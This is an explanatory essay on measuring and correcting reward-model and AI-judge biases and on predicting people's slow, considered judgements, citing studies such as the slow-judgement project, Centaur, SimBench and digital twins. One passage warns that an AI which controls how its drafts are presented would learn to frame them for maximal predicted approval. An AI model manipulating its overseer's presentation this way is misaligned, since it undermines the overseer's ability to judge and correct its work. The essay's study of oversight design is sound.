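Once researchers can measure a bias, they can often remove it with regression. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, published in 2024 by Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, does this for answer length. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. The judge favoured longer answers, so developers could raise their scores by making a model wordier. The length-controlled version estimates how much of the judge's preference is due to length, then calculates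 the result if the answers were equally long.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let $P$ be the probability that the judge prefers system A's answer to system B's, and let $\Delta L$ be the difference in length, in some convenient unit. The regression fits

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\,\Delta L.$$

The difference in length varies from prompt to prompt, so the regression can estimate the effect of length, $b$, separately from the judge's general preference for A, $a$. Suppose A's answers are one unit longer and the judge prefers them 60% of the time, which makes the left side about 0.41. If $b$ is 0.5, then $a$ is about −0.09. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero gives A a win rate of about 48%, so A's apparent lead was due to length.

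That correction is right for comparing the quality of A and B when extra length has no value, but it can be wrong for predicting people's choices. Suppose the overseer also prefers longer answers, with an effect of 0.3. The best prediction of her choices removes only the excess, $0.5-0.3=0.2$, and gives A a win rate of about 55%. The uncorrected judge overestimates how often she would choose A, and the fully corrected judge underestimates it. Someone who knows how much she prefers longer answers could predict both errors.

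Chatbot Arena later published scores that adjust for several aspects of style as well as length. When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled scores to measure the success of their nine trained models, accuracy on human votes predicted success slightly less well, while accuracy on correct answers predicted it as well as before. *Causal Judge Evaluation* calibrates an AI judge against real labels, using answer length as an additional input. This is closer to what an overseer's predictor needs, because it can keep whatever preference for length the labels support.

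Bharadwaj and colleagues instead changed the training data, which partly corrected the reward models' foreseeable errors. They rewrote rejected answers to add a feature such as jargon, and still labelled the other answer in each pair as the one people preferred. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority less often about vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4). Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

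But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and about flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery slightly less favorably, so the new examples made them score both too low. Developers who only want better answers might accept this, but the new examples replaced one foreseeable error in predicting human ratings with another.

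Newer reward models are also less influenced by style. RM-Bench tests whether a model picks the correct answer when the wrong one is more attractively presented. Liu and colleagues report that an older Skywork model was right only 42.1% of the time in the hardest category, which is worse than guessing, while the best new version scored 93.5%. But RM-Bench is another test of correctness. People may be swayed by good presentation too, and a model that never is would then mispredict their ratings.

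### One score for many raters

Developers usually train a reward model on choices from many people, who often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% for a widely used dataset from Anthropic. If a reward model predicts that 60% of raters would prefer an answer, and 60% do, then 60% is the right probability for a rater picked at random from the group. The model may still be wrong about a particular rater in a way that her colleagues could foresee.

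A single score per answer can also misrepresent the group. Suppose 60% of raters rank three drafts A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A reward model has to give each draft one score, and the Bradley–Terry formula then fixes its predictions. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores give these results:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first draft | Reward model's prediction |
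|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, but most prefer A. More data of the same kind won't fix this error, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. Anyone can predict the error by counting the votes on A and B.

B gets the highest score because it wins more of its comparisons than A does. Ranking options by their average success against the others is called a *Borda count*, after an 18th-century voting method. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley–Terry training implicitly applies this rule when the data omits something that affects people's choices, such as which group a rater belongs to.

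Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If 60% of raters slightly prefer one answer and the other 40% find it offensive, the reward model will give it the higher score. A developer who wants to maximize average satisfaction might choose the other answer.

Wang and colleagues propose a reward model that produces many possible scores for an answer instead of one. If some raters would love an answer and others would hate it, the scores can form two clusters. They report that the scores become more divided as human annotators disagree more. A developer can average the scores, or consult someone when they are divided. But the scores don't show which cluster a particular overseer's rating would fall into.

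Predicting individuals' ratings is harder. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the better answer depends on one person's preferences, even the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas. An oracle used for comparison was nearly perfect, so noise in the labels can't explain the gap. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in every area. The foundation has an advantage over most developers here, because it can train its predictor on one overseer's verdicts.

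### Comparing people with models is not a contest

Agreement studies collect human verdicts and model predictions separately and then compare them, so they are not residual contests. Bharadwaj and colleagues come fairly close, since they identify features that a challenger could use. But their participants only chose between answers, and never saw the reward models' predictions or tried to forecast how other people would vote.

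Studies in which people outperform reward models can be misleading for the same reason. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested whether people and reward models could tell a good video from one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. People chose the intended video in 84–100% of pairs, depending on the defect, and beat the best reward model on every type of defect. This suggests that people notice things the models miss, but the labels record which video the researchers had degraded, not which one people preferred. When people compared videos from several trained generators, with no planted defects, they agreed with each other only 59.4% of the time. People who are good at finding defects may be no better than the model at predicting those choices.

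Existing votes would be enough for a useful contest in which challengers try to improve on a reward model's predictions. Suppose challengers saw the model's predictions for votes that were not in its training data, and one of them made their own predictions for 1,000 comparisons that the model rated close to even. The challenger's average score would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a 4-point advantage over the model would be hard to attribute to luck.

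## How well can models predict a person's considered judgement?

People usually rate a chatbot's answer quickly, so a model that predicts those ratings well may still mispredict what the same people would conclude after a week's work. Considered judgements are too expensive to collect in bulk, so *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then training models on both to predict the slow ones. The researchers, from Oxford University and the research organisation Ought, built a dataset for this purpose.

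### The slow-judgement project

The team asked people two kinds of question. *Fermi* questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, called for rough arithmetic, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. *Politifact* questions were about whether a politician's statement was true, and participants could use a search engine. Participants answered both kinds with a probability. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 seconds to reach a slow answer. On Politifact the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgements. The team used volunteers because it couldn't find a way to pay crowd workers that encouraged honest effort without also encouraging them to look up the Fermi answers.

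The models had to predict each person's slow answer, whether or not it was right. To imitate a shortage of slow answers, the team hid most of them during training. In the harshest condition, the models could learn from slow answers for only 3% of the pairs of person and question. The table gives the mean squared errors:

| Method | Fermi, no slow answers hidden | Fermi, 3% left | Politifact, no slow answers hidden | Politifact, 3% left |
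|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Method used for film recommendations | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On Politifact, the best model reduced the error by only 10% compared with always predicting 50%. The last row is a simple rule that uses the correct answer. If a statement is true, it predicts the average probability that people gave to true statements, and if it is false, the average they gave to false ones. This rule beat every model on Politifact, so anyone who knew which statements were true could have improved the models' predictions. In Yudkowsky's terms, the models were inefficient relative to a fact-checker.

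Hiding 97% of the slow answers made predictions only a little worse, but the quick answers in this dataset were unusually good substitutes because they were similar to the slow ones. The result is therefore only mildly encouraging for an overseer who can give just a few considered verdicts. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and they list this as the first of three faults in the dataset.

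They also struggled to separate differences between people from noise. At least half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the team couldn't rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled. Finally, the questions varied a great deal in difficulty, but there were fewer than 2,500 of each kind, too few for the language models of the time to learn which ones people would find hard. The regression ignored both the question's wording and the person's identity, so it had no basis for a prediction when nobody had answered a question before.

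A current language model would probably handle the wording much better, since it has already learned roughly what a blue whale weighs. It wouldn't help with the other two faults, which are in the data.

The team also tried a task closer to an overseer's work, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part. Existing datasets of peer reviews and court verdicts didn't include each person's first impression or record how long they had deliberated. A reviewer's score might reflect two hours of reading or ten minutes, so a model that predicts review scores well may only be predicting what reviewers think after a skim.

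### More time and more confidence

An earlier pilot with paid crowd workers gives a better idea of the effect of extra time. Evans reports in *Predicting Slow Judgment* that accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59% for judgements made within 5 seconds to 79% for those made within 320 seconds. On Politifact, it rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at nine minutes. Guessing would have scored just over 50% on either.

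The correct answers for Politifact came from professional fact-checkers, who reached them after long investigation. An ordinary person's judgement after nine minutes predicted these verdicts only weakly. For a given budget, models predicted them better when the team bought a mixture of quick and slower judgements than when it spent most of the money on the quickest ones. That supports the project's basic idea, although the pilot had only 500 questions of each kind.

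Participants also became much more confident as time passed. On Politifact, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, and their squared error tended to rise. A foundation that gives its overseer more time may therefore get more confident verdicts that are not much better. An accurate predictor of the verdicts she reaches after that extra time would also have to reproduce her overconfidence.

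### Models of human choice

Psychologists have since trained much larger models on human decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They called the result Centaur. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays.

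They tested Centaur on people it had not seen, and then on new experiments. Their scores can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
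| Three slot machines, when training had no three-way version | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | – |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. Centaur did best in every row. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the team had built them.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026) describes fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters trained on the same data. Size did not limit accuracy on familiar experiments, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that predicting new judgements requires different things from predicting familiar ones. If a foundation chose the smallest predictor that matched its overseer's past verdicts, that predictor might be inaccurate once the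 AI started submitting a new kind of draft.

Centaur's accuracy also depends on seeing the same person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which it usually does before predicting each new one. An overseer's predictor may not have those earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to press the J key every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the sequence of keys people had pressed, Centaur beat the specialised models on two.

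So some of Centaur's success comes from patterns in the sequence, such as whether a person tends to repeat a choice or alternate. It did significantly better with the full text, which means it was also using the task description. Sequence patterns are a good way to predict someone playing a slot machine 100 times. But the foundation's overseer reads unrelated drafts, and her last ten verdicts don't help much in predicting the next one unless the model understands what the drafts have in common.

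Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's behaviour doesn't establish that a system reaches its answers as people do, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path to a model of behaviour without cognition. The foundation can accept that if the predictions are right. It should worry more that, according to cognitive scientists cited in Science (2025), Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. A predictor with a better memory than the overseer may wrongly predict that the overseer will notice a contradiction between page 4 and page 180.

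### A beard and a mosquito

Moral judgement seemed to be one of the easier things to predict. In earlier work by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the scenarios resembled text the model had been trained on. They took 30 of them and made small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. In the examples below, negative ratings mean that an act is wrong:

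| Original act, and the change | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly *neighbour* → an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying *things for oneself* → *food for one's children* | +2.56 → −0.32 | +3.70 → +3.81 |

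Anyone who reads the changed sentences can tell which way the model will be wrong, so these errors are foreseeable in the sense that epistemic efficiency rules out. The correlation of 0.95 on the original scenarios did not reveal them. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the best current models may well get the mosquito scenario right. But Schröder and colleagues also report discrepancies for Centaur, even though it was trained on human responses. A foundation could easily copy the method of changing a few words. Its staff could take drafts that the overseer has already judged, alter one important sentence in each, and check whether the prediction changes as much as her verdict does.

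### Predicting a crowd

A model can predict a population's answers without knowing anything about its individual members. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) combined 20 datasets of people's responses to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions, and tested how well 45 language models could predict the share of people who chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming that all options are equally popular scores 0. For example, if 80% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, assuming equal shares is wrong by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% is wrong by 18, so it removes 40% of that error and scores 40.

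The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Centaur scored 8.5, about half the score of a version of Llama trained to follow instructions (16.6). Training on laboratory choices made Centaur slightly better than the raw model, but didn't make it a general predictor of what people think.

The models were worse at predicting particular groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.1 points lower when predicting people of a given age, religion or other characteristic instead of everyone. Averaged over the models, the largest drop was 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so ordinary questions would probably show smaller drops. Scores rose steadily with model size, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best score today is likely to be higher.

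Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it was given more time to reason before answering. The team attributes this to people often answering such questions by rules of thumb, so a model that reasons carefully predicts answers that are too rational. If that is right, reasoning might be more useful for predicting considered judgements, since the person would be reasoning too. SimBench can't test this because its datasets record people's answers to single, self-contained questions.

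### Simulating one named person

The foundation needs to predict one overseer. The most thorough attempt to predict individuals began in 2024, when an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then answered a long social survey, and answered it again two weeks later. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model different amounts of information about each person and had it answer 150 of the survey questions on that person's behalf:

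| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, also trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

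Demographic facts were almost useless for telling people apart. When Claude used them to predict a person's answers, its predictions matched the answers it gave for an unspecified person (75%) more often than the person's own answers (61%). When it used the interview and survey, its predictions matched the person's own answers more often (73%, against 64% for the unspecified person). So a model given a lot of information about an individual can learn something that it couldn't get from a stereotype.

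The best model may be 4 to 14 points short of the noise ceiling, even though the last two rows look close. As with the overseer who disagrees with herself, a model's accuracy can exceed the person's consistency, so with 79.5% consistency the ceiling could be as high as about 89%.

Dividing a simulation's accuracy by the person's own retest consistency can make results look better still. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes a "normalised" accuracy of 0.83 for interviews from an earlier version of the study, where 1 means that the simulation matches the person as well as a retest does. By the same calculation, always giving the sample's most common answer would now score about 0.75.

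Some of the accuracy comes from familiar questions. The smaller model scored 69.0% before it was trained on other people's answers to the survey, and about six points higher afterwards. Claude had no such training, but the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about another four in ten. A model predicting what an overseer will think of a new kind of AI system, before she has studied it, would not have her stated opinion of that system to draw on.

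The extra information also failed to improve predictions of what people did with real money. In five economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice in each game gave 0.28, while people's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Claude expected people to behave more like rational money-makers than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. An overseer's stated principles might be a similarly poor guide to her verdict on a draft from a famous applicant. (Several of the researchers now have stakes in companies that sell simulations of people, though they collected the data before founding them.)

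Studies of *digital twins*, simulations built from a person's earlier survey answers, have given less consistent results. The main dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), covers 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions. A small version of GPT-4.1 predicted their answers to 88 further questions with 71.7% accuracy. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that full survey histories gave an accuracy of 74.8%, barely more than the 74.6% from demographic facts alone, though the histories did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's. Random answers scored as high as 62.9% because the study's accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses.

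Part of the problem may be that the model fails to identify which of the 500 answers matter for a new question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which answers matter for each kind of question. This raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57.3% to 62.3% when scored against one round of the survey, and from 55.8% to 62.6% against another. However, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality scores from people's writing and found that a low average error usually meant that the model's predictions had stayed close to the population average. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also warns that a set of simulated people can match a survey's totals without matching the individuals in it.

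### Does she have one considered judgement?

These studies assume a fixed answer to predict. But people changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, even on survey questions that take a few seconds to answer. Considered judgements might be more stable, because careful thought removes careless mistakes, or less stable, because they involve more steps at which a person could reason differently.

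The pilot for the slow-judgement project found some evidence that people's answers change less as they spend longer on a question. On Politifact, 12% of answers moved from one side of 50% to the other in the second time period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The Fermi figures were similar. But participants mostly stopped well before their time ran out, so some of the drop may be due to people who had stopped thinking about the question. Nine minutes is also a short time over which to study changes in judgement.

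The order in which someone reads the evidence could have a lasting effect on their judgement. Suppose an overseer reads two referees' reports on a borderline draft, one favourable and one critical. She approves the draft 80% of the time if she reads the favourable report first, because she then interprets the critical one charitably, and 40% of the time if she reads the critical one first. If a coin toss decides the order, a model that doesn't know the result should predict a 0.60 chance of approval. That prediction is efficient relative to anyone else who doesn't know the order, but someone who does could correct it to 0.80 or 0.40, lowering the expected squared error by $0.2^2=0.04$.

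To define the target properly, the foundation has to specify how the deliberation will go as well as who will do it. Let $C(x,s)$ be her verdict on draft $x$ after a deliberation $s$, where $s$ includes the reading order, the advisers she consults and how they frame the question. If $m(x)$ is the average of $C(x,s)$ over deliberations, the residual splits in two:

$$C(x,s)-p(x)=\big[C(x,s)-m(x)\big]+\big[m(x)-p(x)\big].$$

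The first bracket is the difference between her conclusion in a particular deliberation and her average conclusion, which nobody can foresee if $s$ is picked at random after the prediction. The second is the predictor's error about that average. Randomising the order of documents and having different advisers present the question would therefore give the predictor a well-defined target, her average conclusion, even though her verdicts would still vary.

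Letting the AI choose $s$ would be a mistake. An AI that writes a draft also decides what goes in the summary and what is left until page 90. If training rewards it for predicted approval under the most favourable presentation, it will learn to produce that presentation. The model's own sensitivity to framing adds another error. Schröder and colleagues cite work by Garcia and colleagues in which reframing a scenario shifted language models' moral judgements more than people's. A predictor with that fault would overestimate how much framing can sway the overseer.

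Averaging doesn't help if thorough deliberation can lead to either of two firm, opposite conclusions. Christiano's definition of considered judgement as a fixed point allows for this, because there can be several fixed points. If the overseer would end up certain that a draft is excellent in 60% of deliberations and certain that it is harmful in the rest, then "0.60" is a correct forecast of her verdict but not a view she would ever hold. The foundation would need a separate rule for such cases, such as counting a divided forecast as a reason not to fund the draft, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't help it choose the rule.

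### Judging work nobody has seen before

Suppose the foundation's AI designs a new kind of clinical trial. The overseer has no opinion about it yet and has to form one by reading, calculating and asking people. The predictor has to work out what she would conclude. Survey participants mostly report attitudes they already have, and someone in a slot-machine experiment learns within minutes whether a choice paid off. Neither task is much like spending a week assessing an unfamiliar design whose faults may not show for years.

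A direct test would need the overseer's five-minute impression of each piece of work and her verdict after a week, with some pieces judged twice under different reading orders. The developers would also have to keep entire types of work out of the model's training data, since a random selection of drafts would mostly test it on types it has already seen. At one verdict a week, she would produce about 50 a year. If the predictor got 70% of them right, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points. If only ten of the 50 were of a new type, the standard error for those would be about 14.5 points, and the foundation could hardly tell a predictor with 70% accuracy from guessing.

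Using several overseers would produce verdicts faster, but the data would then include their disagreements, as it did in the slow-judgement project. Five-minute impressions are easy to collect and could supply some of the missing data, but they help least on work whose faults take days to find.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* set a more modest goal, a system that recognises when a situation is unlike any it has seen and then asks a person or does something known to be safe. When it can't foresee the verdict on the new trial design, such a predictor only has to give a probability near 50%, or a warning, instead of a confident 95%. Ten verdicts could reveal that a predictor is confidently wrong about half the cases in a new type of work, but not that it is wrong about one in fifty.
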